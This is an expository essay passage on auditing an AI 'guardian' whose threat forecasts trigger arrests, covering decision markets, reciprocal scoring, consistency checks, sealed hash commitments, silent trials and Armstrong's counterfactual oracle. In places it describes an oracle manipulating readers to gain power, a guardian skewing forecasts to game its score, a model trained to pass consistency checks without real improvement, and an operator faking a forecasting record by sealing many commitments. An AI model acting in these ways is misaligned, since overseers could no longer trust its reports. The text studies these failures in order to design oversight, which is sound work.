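The contest questions also resolve regardless of what the forecaster does. A guardian's most important forecasts, however, are conditional forecasts about what will happen if it does not intervene. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems have not yet been shown to perform well on conditional forecasts.

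## Scoring forecasts about what would have happened without action

Auditors cannot use the register to test the forecasts of 0.40 that led the guardian to act 200 times, because each forecast described what would happen if the guardian did nothing. Researchers have proposed several ways to score such forecasts, or at least to give forecasters a reason to be honest. Decision markets let people bet on the outcome of each option. Other methods replace the missing outcome with something observable, such as another group's forecast, the guardian's own answers to related questions, or the opinion of experts who read the file.

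### Decision markets

A prediction market trades contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents is a forecast of 0.40. A decision market runs one such market for each option and cancels the bets on the options that the decision-maker rejects. For the man with the rented garage, there would be an arrest contract and a no-arrest contract, each paying $1 if a bomb goes off in March. If the police arrest him, the exchange refunds everyone who traded the no-arrest contract, and vice versa. If the no-arrest contract traded at 40 cents and the arrest contract at 5 cents just before the decision, the prices would suggest that an arrest lowers the risk by 35 percentage points.

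The economist Robin Hanson has argued for conditional markets since 1999. In the version he calls futarchy, voters choose the goals and markets choose the policies. *Conditional Markets*, his set of slides from 2002, compares the price of a bet on war if the United States moves troops with the price if it does not, which is close to a guardian's question. Such a market pools knowledge scattered among many people and pays whoever corrects a wrong price. Open Philanthropy (2014) recorded Hanson's plan for a demonstration, with markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies conditional on the chief executive leaving within the quarter. He guessed that it would cost about $1 million to start. The example suits a demonstration because the question is clear and everyone can see the decision and its consequences fairly soon. A guardian's cases would often be secret, and if it acted, no one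 could observe the consequences of inaction.

Even an efficient price answers a different question from the auditor's. It estimates P(harm | no action), the frequency of harm in the cases where the guardian chooses to hold back. The auditor wants P(harm | do(no action)), the frequency if somebody made the guardian hold back whatever it knew. These differ whenever the guardian knows something that the traders don't. Suppose there are two kinds of suspect who look the same to traders, and the guardian has an informant who can usually tell them apart:

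| Suspects | Share of all suspects | Chance of attack without action | Share the guardian arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 50% | 0.70 | 90% |
| Idle | 50% | 0.10 | 10% |

If nobody intervened, 40 per cent of all these suspects would attack. But the no-arrest bets stand only for the suspects the guardian leaves alone, of whom nine-tenths are idle and 16 per cent attack. A trader who paid 40 cents would lose money on average, so the price settles near 16 cents. Of the suspects the guardian arrested, 64 per cent would have attacked. An auditor who applied the market price to the arrests would credit the guardian with a quarter of the attacks it averted.

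### The argument over futarchy

In *Decision Selection Bias*, his name for this problem, Hanson argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices don't reflect. He therefore recommends letting the market make the decision or having the decision-makers trade in it, and telling everyone exactly when the decision will come. In the example, if the guardian arrests exactly the suspects whom the informant calls serious, traders who heard the informant would correctly price the no-arrest contract at 64 cents for those suspects and 16 cents for the rest.

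In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight argued that putting the market in charge doesn't help. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B if other people may find out which kind it is. The trader collects $1 if coin B always lands heads, and gets a refund if it always lands tails, because its price collapses. Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, set up this market and promised to reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, coin B's price rose to 90 per cent.

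The same mechanism would push the price down in a guardian's no-arrest market. If late evidence shows that the threat is real, the guardian acts and the exchange refunds the bets. Traders therefore price the contract for cases where the late evidence is reassuring.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the coin prices are badly biased. He attributes the bias to the order of events, in which the market sets a price, then information arrives, then someone decides. He advises avoiding that order, if necessary by running a new market before each possible decision time with "wait" as one of the options. The Manifold newsletter's writer also accepts the result and compares it to gerrymandering, a real defect that careful design can limit. The newsletter describes a second experiment in which Manifold's traders used decision markets to play rock-paper-scissors against one user and won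 4–3, though the writer doesn't consider this a meaningful test.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that Hanson's remedies fail because traders can create the bias among themselves. Its example is a proposal to build a giant, half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that a country approves such things only when its economy is strong, they will expect a strong economy if the bull is approved. The approval contract then trades higher even though every trader knows that the bull wastes money. There is little evidence from real markets. In the mid-2000s Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features, conditional on the company testing them. Features with low and middling prices turned out to be overpriced, perhaps because traders assumed that any feature Ford chose to test had merit. But Ford later indicated that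 it had never shown some of these features to customers and may have unwound those bets, which would also explain the prices.

Most of this dispute is about whether markets choose the better option. Auditing a guardian is harder because it requires an accurate forecast for the option the guardian rejected. The commenter So8res, replying to Dynomight, defends markets as a way of choosing. He argues that nobody should push an option into first place unless they believe it is worth choosing, because their bet may cause it to be chosen. But he concedes that the prices of unlikely options needn't be accurate as counterfactuals. Inaction is one of these unlikely options when the guardian will almost certainly arrest a suspect.

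### Why honest bets need a chance of inaction

Cancelled bets also give a forecaster a reason to lie. Suppose a guardian has the police arrest a suspect whenever an outside expert puts the risk of an attack without an arrest above 0.20. The expert forecasts the risk both with and without an arrest, but receives a Brier score only on the forecast for the option the guardian chooses. The expert believes the risk is 0.15 without an arrest and 0.05 with one. If the expert reports honestly, the police make no arrest and the expected penalty is 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13. If the expert claims that the risk without an arrest is 0.25, the police arrest the suspect, nobody scores the false forecast, and the expected penalty on the other forecast is 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

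Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, worked out how to remove this incentive. The decision-maker has to choose at random, with every option having some chance, and has to divide the score by the chance that the chosen option had. Suppose the guardian holds back with probability φ. The no-action forecast counts only in those cases, but it counts 1/φ times as much, so its expected contribution is

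φ × (1/φ) × expected score = expected score

The same cancellation holds for the forecast with action. The forecaster's expected total no longer depends on what the guardian does, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision, and a proper scoring rule rewards honesty about each option. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that decision rules without randomness, such as always taking the option with the best forecast, do not always reward truthful reports, whatever scoring rule they use. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out the drawback of randomizing, which is that the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option with a worse forecast.

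If the guardian has a 1 per cent chance of holding back, the weight is 100. An honest forecast of 0.40 then adds nothing to the penalty in the 99 per cent of cases where the guardian acts. When it holds back, the forecast adds 36 if harm follows and 16 if it doesn't. Over many cases the penalty averages 0.24 per case, the same as an ordinary Brier score. But the guardian in the example acts on 200 threats a year, so it would hold back only about twice a year, and in 13 per cent of years it would not hold back at all. To tell an honest 0.40 from an exaggerated 0.90 with reasonable confidence, an auditor would need about 15 to 20 cases where the guardian held back, which would take eight to ten years to collect. If the forecasts of 0.40 were right, six to eight of those cases would end in attacks that the guardian could have tried to stop.

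Hanson suggests a less demanding arrangement, in which a futarchy randomly rejects about 5 per cent of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. A guardian would then leave alone one in twenty of the suspects it was about to arrest. A reader commenting on his post asks whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the random choice, and the informant example suggests that they would. Adding 5 per cent of the intended arrests to the pool of suspects left alone moves the price only from 16 to 18 cents, because the guardian chose to leave most of that pool alone. If the exchange honours only the bets on randomly spared suspects, the price becomes 64 cents, the number the auditor was looking for.

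But honouring so few bets makes it cheap to maintain a false price. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a contractor who bids up the market's estimate of their own work when only 1 per cent of markets settle. If officials follow the prices 80 per cent of the time, the contractor could risk about 160 times the value of the contract and still expect to profit. An honest trader would have to tie up as much money to correct the price, with the same small chance of being paid. A guardian's operator who wanted arrests to look necessary could manipulate the price of the no-arrest contract in the same way.

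Chen's result also assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. Boutilier, a computer scientist, studied experts who also have a stake in the decision and so usually gain by misreporting. His remedy is a payment that offsets the expert's interest, but this would be hard to set for an operator whose budget and authority depend on the guardian appearing useful. In a later article, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues also analyse paying a single expert to recommend an action, with the payment set so that the expert's interests match the decision-maker's. This may produce good decisions, but it gives an auditor no probability to check.

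A public market on whether a particular man will bomb a station also has a practical problem, because it would warn him. A closed market among cleared analysts would avoid that but would have few traders.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring doesn't require the guardian to withhold action at random. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that can never be resolved. Two groups of skilled forecasters consider the same question separately, and each forecaster is scored on how close their answer is to the other group's typical answer. Since the groups can't communicate, a forecaster's best guess at the other group's answer is usually the answer the evidence supports. An auditor could give two groups the guardian's file on a suspect and ask both how likely an attack would have been without an arrest.

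*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to introspection, a proper scoring rule or reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than introspection and slightly, but not significantly, less accurate forecasts than the proper scoring rule. People in the two scoring groups spent similar amounts of time on the questions and consulted similar numbers of sources. This limited evidence suggests that reciprocal scoring can make people work hard on a question whose answer they will never learn.

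According to the same review, the setup was closer to scoring people against a fixed stand-in for the truth than to having two groups score each other. It also had to use questions with known answers, because measuring accuracy requires them. A second study applied the method to outcomes that nobody could observe, so it could only demonstrate how the method would work.

The method's weakness is that forecasters who share a mistake get a perfect score. Suppose both groups believe an informant who is lying, and both put the chance of an attack at 0.80 when it is really 0.10. The squared difference between their forecasts is zero. If one analyst then learns that the informant made the story up, reporting 0.10 would bring a penalty of 0.49, while repeating 0.80 would bring none. The method therefore discourages analysts from using private knowledge that might expose a needless arrest, unless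 they expect the other group to have it too.

Agreement between forecasters is more likely to mislead when the forecasters are AI systems. Two copies of one model will agree closely whether or not they are right, and different models trained on much the same text may share many errors. Agreement between the guardian and a second system is stronger evidence if the second system was trained differently and chosen by people who don't work for the operator. Even then, if both systems read a file that the guardian compiled, both will miss whatever the guardian left out.

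### Contradictions between forecasts

An auditor can find some errors without any outcome or second opinion, by asking the guardian related questions and checking whether the answers fit together. Suppose it gives these no-action forecasts for March:

- a bomb goes off at the central station: 0.40
- a bomb goes off anywhere in the city: 0.30

The station is in the city, so the probability of a bombing in the city can't be lower than the probability of a bombing at the station. If the guardian had to trade at its own prices, a trader could sell it the station contract for 40 cents and buy the city contract from it for 30, keeping 10 cents. If the station is bombed, both contracts pay $1 and the payments cancel. If a bomb goes off only elsewhere in the city, the trader gains another dollar. The trader can't lose, so at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. The check still works after the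 police have arrested the suspect, though it doesn't show the auditor which forecast to correct.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) developed this approach for systems whose answers people can't easily verify. The researchers found contradictions in all three areas they tested. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse as well as better over time, and an AI judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to his record. The bail test would transfer well to a guardian, since an auditor could add evidence of innocence to a suspect's file and see whether the forecast probability of harm rises.

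A successor, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), measures the size of a contradiction between forecasts by the profit a trader could make from it. Among the AI forecasters tested, those with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores once outcomes were known. This supports using the checks as an early warning, but it doesn't establish that a consistent forecaster is accurate on questions that never resolve.

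Consistency checks compare forecasts only with one another, so a forecaster can pass every check even if all its forecasts are wrong. Suppose a guardian believes in a terrorist network that doesn't exist. It puts the chance of an attack at the station at 0.30, of one elsewhere in the city at 0.10 (never both), of one anywhere in the city at 0.40, and of none at 0.60. These numbers are consistent, but if the true chance of any attack is 0.005, all four are badly wrong. Any set of forecasts calculated from a single probability model will pass, even if the model describes an imaginary world. A developer could also train a guardian to pass the checks without improving its knowledge of threats.

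The checks are more useful when they connect a forecast that the auditor can't test to one that the auditor can. For example, the guardian's forecast of 0.90 for the man with the garage would be hard to reconcile with its answer to another question that only half of the people with such explosives attack within a month. The auditor still doesn't know the right probability, but the operator has to explain why this man was so much more dangerous than the others.

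### Expert guesses about missing outcomes

Hospitals face a similar problem with patients who remain in a coma after being resuscitated from cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the expectation was right. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients from one American medical centre. For 1,429 of them, the record doesn't show whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew life support (867 patients) or the patient had organ failure or another cardiac arrest (562 patients).

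Three to five experts had reviewed each of the 1,429 cases for an earlier study. They read summaries without names and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose among seven ranges, from no chance to more than 50 per cent, and most answers were 1 per cent or lower.

Shen and colleagues trained some prediction models only on patients with visible outcomes, and others on the experts' estimates as well. The table shows three of their neural networks, and its last column gives the average distance between a model's forecast and the experts' mean estimate.

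| Model | Area under the ROC curve, visible outcomes | Brier score, visible outcomes | Distance from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

All three models rank the visible patients equally well, so an evaluation based on ranking alone would score them the same. But the first model's estimates of the hidden patients' chances of recovery differ from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points. The third agrees closely with the experts, but its Brier score on the visible patients is far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50 per cent. Some of its agreement with the experts comes from giving nearly everyone a very low chance, including patients the experts considered more hopeful. Shen and colleagues conclude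 that no single model is best and that developers have to choose a point on this trade-off openly.

There is some reason to side with the experts about the hidden patients. Of the patients with visible outcomes, 68 per cent recovered, so a model trained only on them learns from an unusually fortunate group. About two-thirds of the hidden patients were in a coma with loss of brainstem reflexes, the most severe category, compared with 9 per cent of those who recovered. But patients with visible poor outcomes were about as severely affected as the hidden patients, so severity alone can't confirm recovery estimates as low as 1 per cent. The experts may also share the pessimism that led their colleagues to withdraw treatment. Shen and colleagues call the estimates imperfect and don't treat agreement with them as accuracy.

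A guardian's auditor could copy the procedure. Three analysts would read each file as it stood just before the intervention, without knowing what the guardian forecast or did, and estimate the chance of harm if nobody acted. For 200 interventions a year this would take 600 readings, which seems manageable. The auditor should mix in old cases with known outcomes in which the guardian did not intervene, so that it can score the analysts' calibration on at least part of their work. If the analysts typically estimate 0.05 where the guardian forecast 0.40, the operator has a serious discrepancy to explain.

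The value of such a panel depends on where its members got their experience. Specialists in cardiac arrest have treated many patients who stayed on life support and know how those patients fared. Analysts of ordinary fraud or burglary may have comparable experience. For a new kind of weapon, or a type of plot that the authorities always stop, there may be no analyst who has seen what happens when nobody intervenes.

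## Sealing predictions and opening them later

Entries in a guardian's register name suspects, places and dates, so publishing them before the police act could ruin an operation. But if the operator keeps them private until afterwards, outsiders can't be sure it hasn't rewritten them. A cryptographic commitment deals with this problem by fixing a message at a date without revealing it. The guardian publishes a short code today and releases the forecast months later, and anyone can check that the two match.

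### Reasons for secrecy

Publishing a prediction can tip off whoever poses the threat. A man who reads that the police expect to find explosives in his garage will move them. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in American courts, which often seal surveillance cases and forbid technology companies to tell the users concerned. A target who learned of an investigation could sabotage it, but the public also wants assurance that the authorities don't abuse their powers.

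Some forecasts contain dangerous information. If a guardian blocks an order of laboratory equipment because of what the buyer could make with it, other people might learn how to make it from a readable entry in the register.

Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run that makes it fail. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) sealed their forecasts of when financial bubbles would end to avoid problems of "liability, ethics and speculation".

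### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its digest or to find two files with the same digest.

To seal its forecast about the man with the garage, the guardian takes four steps:

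1. It writes the entry, with the event, the time window, the probabilities and the precursors.
2. It generates a long random string and attaches it to the entry.
3. It computes the digest of the two together and sends it to an outside body, which publishes it with the date.
4. On the opening day it releases the entry and the random string. Anyone can compute the digest again and compare it with the published one.

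The random string prevents guessing. Suppose the entry contained only a name, a probability with two decimals and a starting date in March. In a city of a million adults, there would be about 3 billion possible entries, and a suspect with a good graphics card could compute the digest of every entry within seconds and see which one matched. With 256 random bits attached, there are far too many possibilities to try.

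A match shows that the entry existed in exactly those words by the publication date. It doesn't show that the forecast was right or that the guardian sealed no others. The date is only as reliable as whoever recorded it, so Sornette and colleagues put their digests on a public preprint server whose timestamps they couldn't control.

The hash function itself can fail. Sornette and colleagues first published digests made with MD5, an older function, and added SHA-2 digests four days later because of concern about MD5's weaknesses. The cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger had already demonstrated such a weakness in 2007 by publishing a single MD5 digest as their sealed prediction of the next American president. They had prepared 12 files naming different winners, all with that digest, so they could have opened whichever one turned out to be right. A guardian whose entries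 stay sealed for decades would have to reseal them with a newer function before the old one breaks.

### The many-envelopes attack

A dishonest forecaster can fake a perfect record without breaking the hash function. Ten yes/no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers. The forecaster seals each sequence separately and publishes the 1,024 digests under different names. Once the answers are known, the forecaster opens the one sequence that is entirely correct and doesn't mention the rest. Someone who had sealed only one sequence of guesses would have had about a 0.1 per cent chance of the same result. To look less suspicious, the forecaster could instead open one of the ten sequences with nine correct answers or one of the 45 with eight.

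A guardian's operator could do this with precursors. Before an arrest, it could seal a separate prediction for every combination of ten items the police might find in the suspect's home. After the search, it would open only the prediction that matched and claim to have known the result for all ten items. Making the digests takes almost no computation, and no one can tell from one digest that the others exist.

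Limiting the operator to one published digest doesn't solve the problem. Cryptographers can combine thousands of digests into a single one in such a way that the owner can later open any one entry without showing the others. The rules for the register therefore have to cover the whole procedure:

- The operator keeps one official log with numbered entries, and a forecast sealed anywhere else doesn't count. The log is append-only, meaning that the operator can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones. To enforce this, each entry includes the digest of the entry before it. Altering entry 57 would change its digest, and then entry 58 would no longer fit. Auditors keep copies of the latest digest and compare them, in case the operator shows different logs to different people.
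- The operator must open every entry. If it refuses, or claims to have lost the random string, the auditor gives the entry the worst possible score.
- Everyone knows the opening date beforehand, so the operator can't wait for a moment when the record looks good. If a plot is still live on that date, a judge could postpone the opening of that entry, and the auditor would publish the number of postponements.

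With these rules the attack fails, because opening all 1,024 envelopes would show a forecaster who was right half the time.

Sornette and colleagues followed most of this procedure voluntarily. They announced the opening date in advance, promised to reveal every forecast and kept all the digests in one public document with numbered versions. They also said they weren't running a similar experiment elsewhere, which readers had to take on trust. On 3 May 2010 they opened all four forecasts. By their own account, the Brazilian share index and the price of gold had changed course within the forecast periods, but a bond index had changed course a month or two before they published. Cotton was a partial success or failure, since its price fell 12 per cent in the forecast period but then recovered.

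The scoring was weak because the researchers sealed the forecasts without defining success, and they acknowledged that a fixed definition would have been preferable. The Brazilian index's large fall, of 11 per cent, came about two weeks after the forecast period ended. They counted the forecast as correct because other measures, such as the share of days on which the index rose, had peaked within the period. This may be a sensible reading, but a critic could have chosen a different measure and reached the opposite verdict. Sealing a forecast is of limited use unless the entry also includes a rule for scoring it.

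### Proving that decisions followed a secret rule

Opening an entry reveals everything in it, and some entries may be too sensitive to open for a long time. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without disclosing the secret. In the standard illustration, a colour-blind sceptic thinks a red ball and a green ball are identical. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. Someone who can see the colours will always know. A bluffer would be right half the time, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 20 rounds. The sceptic is eventually convinced that the balls differ, but she never learns which one is red.

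Kroll and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to hold automated decisions to account. They aim for procedural regularity, which a blog post about the work, *accountable algorithms* (2016), defines as making decisions under a rule announced beforehand and applied consistently in all cases. A guardian's operator would seal the rule in a commitment instead of announcing it. The rule might be "request an arrest if the no-action forecast exceeds 0.20", and the operator would also seal the model that makes the forecasts. For each case, it would seal the inputs and the decision, then publish a proof that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed inputs, gives the sealed decision. Anyone could check the proof without learning the suspect's name, the evidence or the threshold.

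An operator who secretly used a threshold of 0.05 for political opponents could not produce a valid proof for those arrests. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* points out that the public gets this assurance immediately, while the sealed records remain available for later investigation. *Accountable Algorithms* also lists fair random choices among its tools, which would matter if the guardian had to withhold action at random in some cases.

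However, the proof covers only the step from inputs to decision. It would still be valid if an informant had lied, or if the rule ordered the arrest of everyone with a certain surname, as long as the guardian applied the rule consistently. Proving that a large neural network produced a particular output also takes far more computation than running the network. The operator could avoid most of that computation by proving only that the sealed forecast exceeded the sealed threshold, but then the proof would not show where the forecast came from.

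Frankle and colleagues extend the idea to several institutions that watch one another. Their design for the American courts has judges, law enforcement agencies and companies each publish commitments to their surveillance actions and prove in zero knowledge that their behaviour is consistent. The institutions also calculate joint statistics by multi-party computation, which lets them find a total without showing one another their figures. Three police forces that had made 40, 70 and 90 arrests at a guardian's request could publish just the total, 200. If the guardian's log contained only 180 requests, the auditor would know that 20 entries were missing.

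This is better evidence of completeness than the operator's word, though it fails if the police and the operator leave out the same arrests. Frankle and colleagues showed that their methods run efficiently at the scale of the US federal judiciary, so computing power should not be an obstacle to this part for a guardian that intervenes a few hundred times a year. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a related system of records for cases where the rules are secret too. The system prevents back-dating and requires the record-keeper to account for any deleted record.

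### Whose forecast to seal, and whether to act on it

If the guardian seals its forecast and then has the suspect arrested, the seal protects the evidence and stops the operator from rewriting the entry. But the auditor still can't observe what would have happened without the arrest, so sealing the entry doesn't let the auditor score any more of it.

Hospitals have the same trouble with models that doctors act on. In an example from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis seems to exaggerate the risk because the doctors' treatment works. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that if a model gets worse at ranking patients by risk after deployment, that may be a sign that using it helped them. It also shows that a model can stay accurate while its use harms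 patients.

Sealing also works for rival forecasters, such as a panel of outside analysts who read the file on the suspect. Before they learn what the guardian concluded, they seal their own forecasts of what will happen if nobody intervenes. The guardian seals its forecast too, and everyone opens them on the same day. This prevents copying, and it stops an analyst who missed the danger from claiming, after a dramatic search of the suspect's garage, to have seen it all along. But if the police arrested the suspect, the rivals' forecasts are as untestable as the guardian's.

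An auditor can observe what happens without intervention only if nobody acts on the guardian's forecast. The guardian therefore seals the forecast and warns no one, and the auditor waits to see whether the predicted bomb goes off. The obvious objection is that this could allow a preventable explosion.

"Nobody acts" also needs a careful definition. The police would continue their ordinary work during such a test and might find the suspect themselves, so the test would show what happens without the guardian, rather than what happens if nobody does anything. Testing without the guardian is probably more useful for deciding whether the guardian is worth having, but the no-action forecast must then also assume that the police keep working, or the score will be wrong.

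### Silent trials of medical AI

Hospitals sometimes test a predictive model in a silent trial, running it on real patients as they arrive and storing the predictions where the doctors can't see them. The patients receive their usual care, and researchers later compare the predictions with what happened.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Many cases resolve without treatment, but some need surgery. The model estimated from ultrasound images which kidneys were obstructed and would need an operation. It had done well on a random fifth of the older data, held back for testing. From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded its predictions for new patients while the clinical team worked without them.

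| Test | Kidneys | Area under the ROC curve | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Other kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older data kept back for testing | a fifth of 1,643 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after repairs | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney and was no better than guessing at telling obstructed kidneys from the others. The team suspected that differences in the new patients were to blame, since they were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the area under the curve only to 0.51. The main cause was that the older images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Performance recovered once the team saved the new images as JPEGs. The second silent trial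 is better evidence than the repaired result because the team had used the first set of patients to find the fault.

If surgeons had operated on every kidney that the model flagged in the first trial, 387 of the 523 operations would have been unnecessary. The mistake would have been hidden because no flagged kidney would have been left untreated for comparison. A guardian with a similar fault would order far too many arrests and seem to have prevented every attack it predicted.

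The comparison is limited because the study's model was predicting a decision by doctors. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery. The doctors didn't know the predictions, which keeps the test fair, but they could have been wrong about who needed an operation. The equivalent for a guardian would be to predict whom the police will arrest. Whether a bomb goes off is a better outcome to score, but waiting to find out is more dangerous.

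Such drops in performance aren't unusual, though Kwong's was extreme. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found that strong results on old data often did not last when researchers tested the models on new patients or in other hospitals. Exceptions included a Dutch model for blood cultures, whose monitored performance stayed stable while its predictions were hidden from doctors. El Arab and colleagues call the direct evidence from live use limited, and much of it comes from radiology in rich countries. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The system ran silently on 884 notes between May and July 2025, and it did somewhat worse than on older notes but remained useful.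 It detected events that had already happened, so the result is weaker evidence about forecasting.

Silent trials are usually short. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* looked at hospital systems that predict when adult patients will deteriorate. The silent evaluations lasted between half a month and ten months and averaged 4.4 months.

In 4.4 months, the guardian in the running example would encounter about 73 threats on which it would normally act. If its forecasts of 0.40 were right, about 29 would end in harm. If the true chance was 0.005, most likely none would, and if it was 0.90, about 66 would. The two guardians that could file the same record after ten years of interventions would therefore be easy to tell apart after a few months without them. Even ten cases would be informative, since the chance of ten harmless outcomes in a row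 is only 0.6 per cent if each threat has a 0.40 chance of being carried out.

Keeping the forecasts sealed could allow up to 29 attacks that the guardian forecast and might have stopped. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent deployment complicates informed consent and clinical equipoise, the uncertainty about which option is better that normally justifies an experiment on patients. Doctors can defend a silent trial of an untested model because the patients still get the best care available without it. A government could defend sealing a new guardian's forecasts in the same way while it has no evidence that they are accurate. That defense gets weaker as the trial succeeds, and after the first few forecast attacks had taken place, few people would accept keeping the next forecast sealed.

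A silent trial is therefore most suitable before the guardian receives any authority, and for threats where a missed case is tolerable, such as card fraud or minor intrusions into a computer network. It also doesn't test the effect of intervening. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent deployment can measure a system's accuracy on incoming cases but can't directly establish how using the system would change doctors' work. Similarly, a guardian's silent trial would reveal Y(0) but not whether an arrest would have prevented the attack. The result can also go out of date. The hydronephrosis model failed because of a change in file format, so a guardian that passed its trial one year could fail the next because of a similarly minor technical change, after it had started acting and the outcomes could no longer be observed.

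### The counterfactual oracle

A guardian could permanently seal a small random share of its forecasts instead of sealing every forecast for a few months. Stuart Armstrong proposed a similar design for a different purpose. His design concerns oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry that a very capable oracle would choose answers that manipulate its readers, for instance into giving it more power. Their counterfactual oracle can gain nothing by manipulating readers, because it earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

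Each time someone asks the oracle a question, a random event called an erasure occurs with some small probability. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

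where *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the real outcome, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a proper scoring rule, written here so that higher is better. All cases with *I* = 0 contribute nothing, so the oracle maximises its expected reward by giving the best forecast for the cases with *I* = 1. This is the expected value of *F* given an erasure, in other words the outcome to expect if nobody reads the answer.

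Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Predictions that people read were partly self-fulfilling, because the company then made 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The network learned only from erasures. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not when people read the answer, because it was correctly predicting what would have happened without its influence. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on the answers people read could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

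A guardian has the opposite problem, since its warnings are supposed to prove false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.40 without an arrest and 0.05 with one, and the police arrest anyone whose forecast exceeds 0.20. If the guardian is scored on whatever happens, no forecast will be accurate. A forecast of 0.40 leads to an arrest, which lowers the chance to 0.05, while a forecast of 0.05 leads to no arrest and leaves the chance at 0.40. Under the Brier score, the guardian's best choice is a forecast barely above 0.20, with an expected penalty of about 0.07, compared with 0.17 for the honest answer of 0.40. If it is scored only in erasures, where nobody makes an arrest, its best forecast is 0.40.

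The design works only if the automatic system can check the outcome in question and is safe from tampering. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody actually tries the treatment after the answer is erased. They also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased, because the first oracle might predict this and describe a world in which people act on the second one's answer. For a guardian, this means that the police could not turn to a backup system whenever the main one gave no answer, although a responsible police force would want to.

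An erasure rate of 1 per cent would produce evidence as slowly as a decision market that holds back at random equally often, and would carry the same risk of letting a real attack happen. The scoring also removes only the guardian's incentive to misreport, so a guardian that sincerely overestimates threats would keep doing so until enough erasures had corrected it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in the planning world, a model that the system uses to choose its answers. This avoids withholding real warnings. But the no-action forecast depends on how well that model represents what happens when nobody intervenes, and imagined erasures produce no outcomes that an auditor could use to check it.

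## Following up flagged cases in which nothing was done

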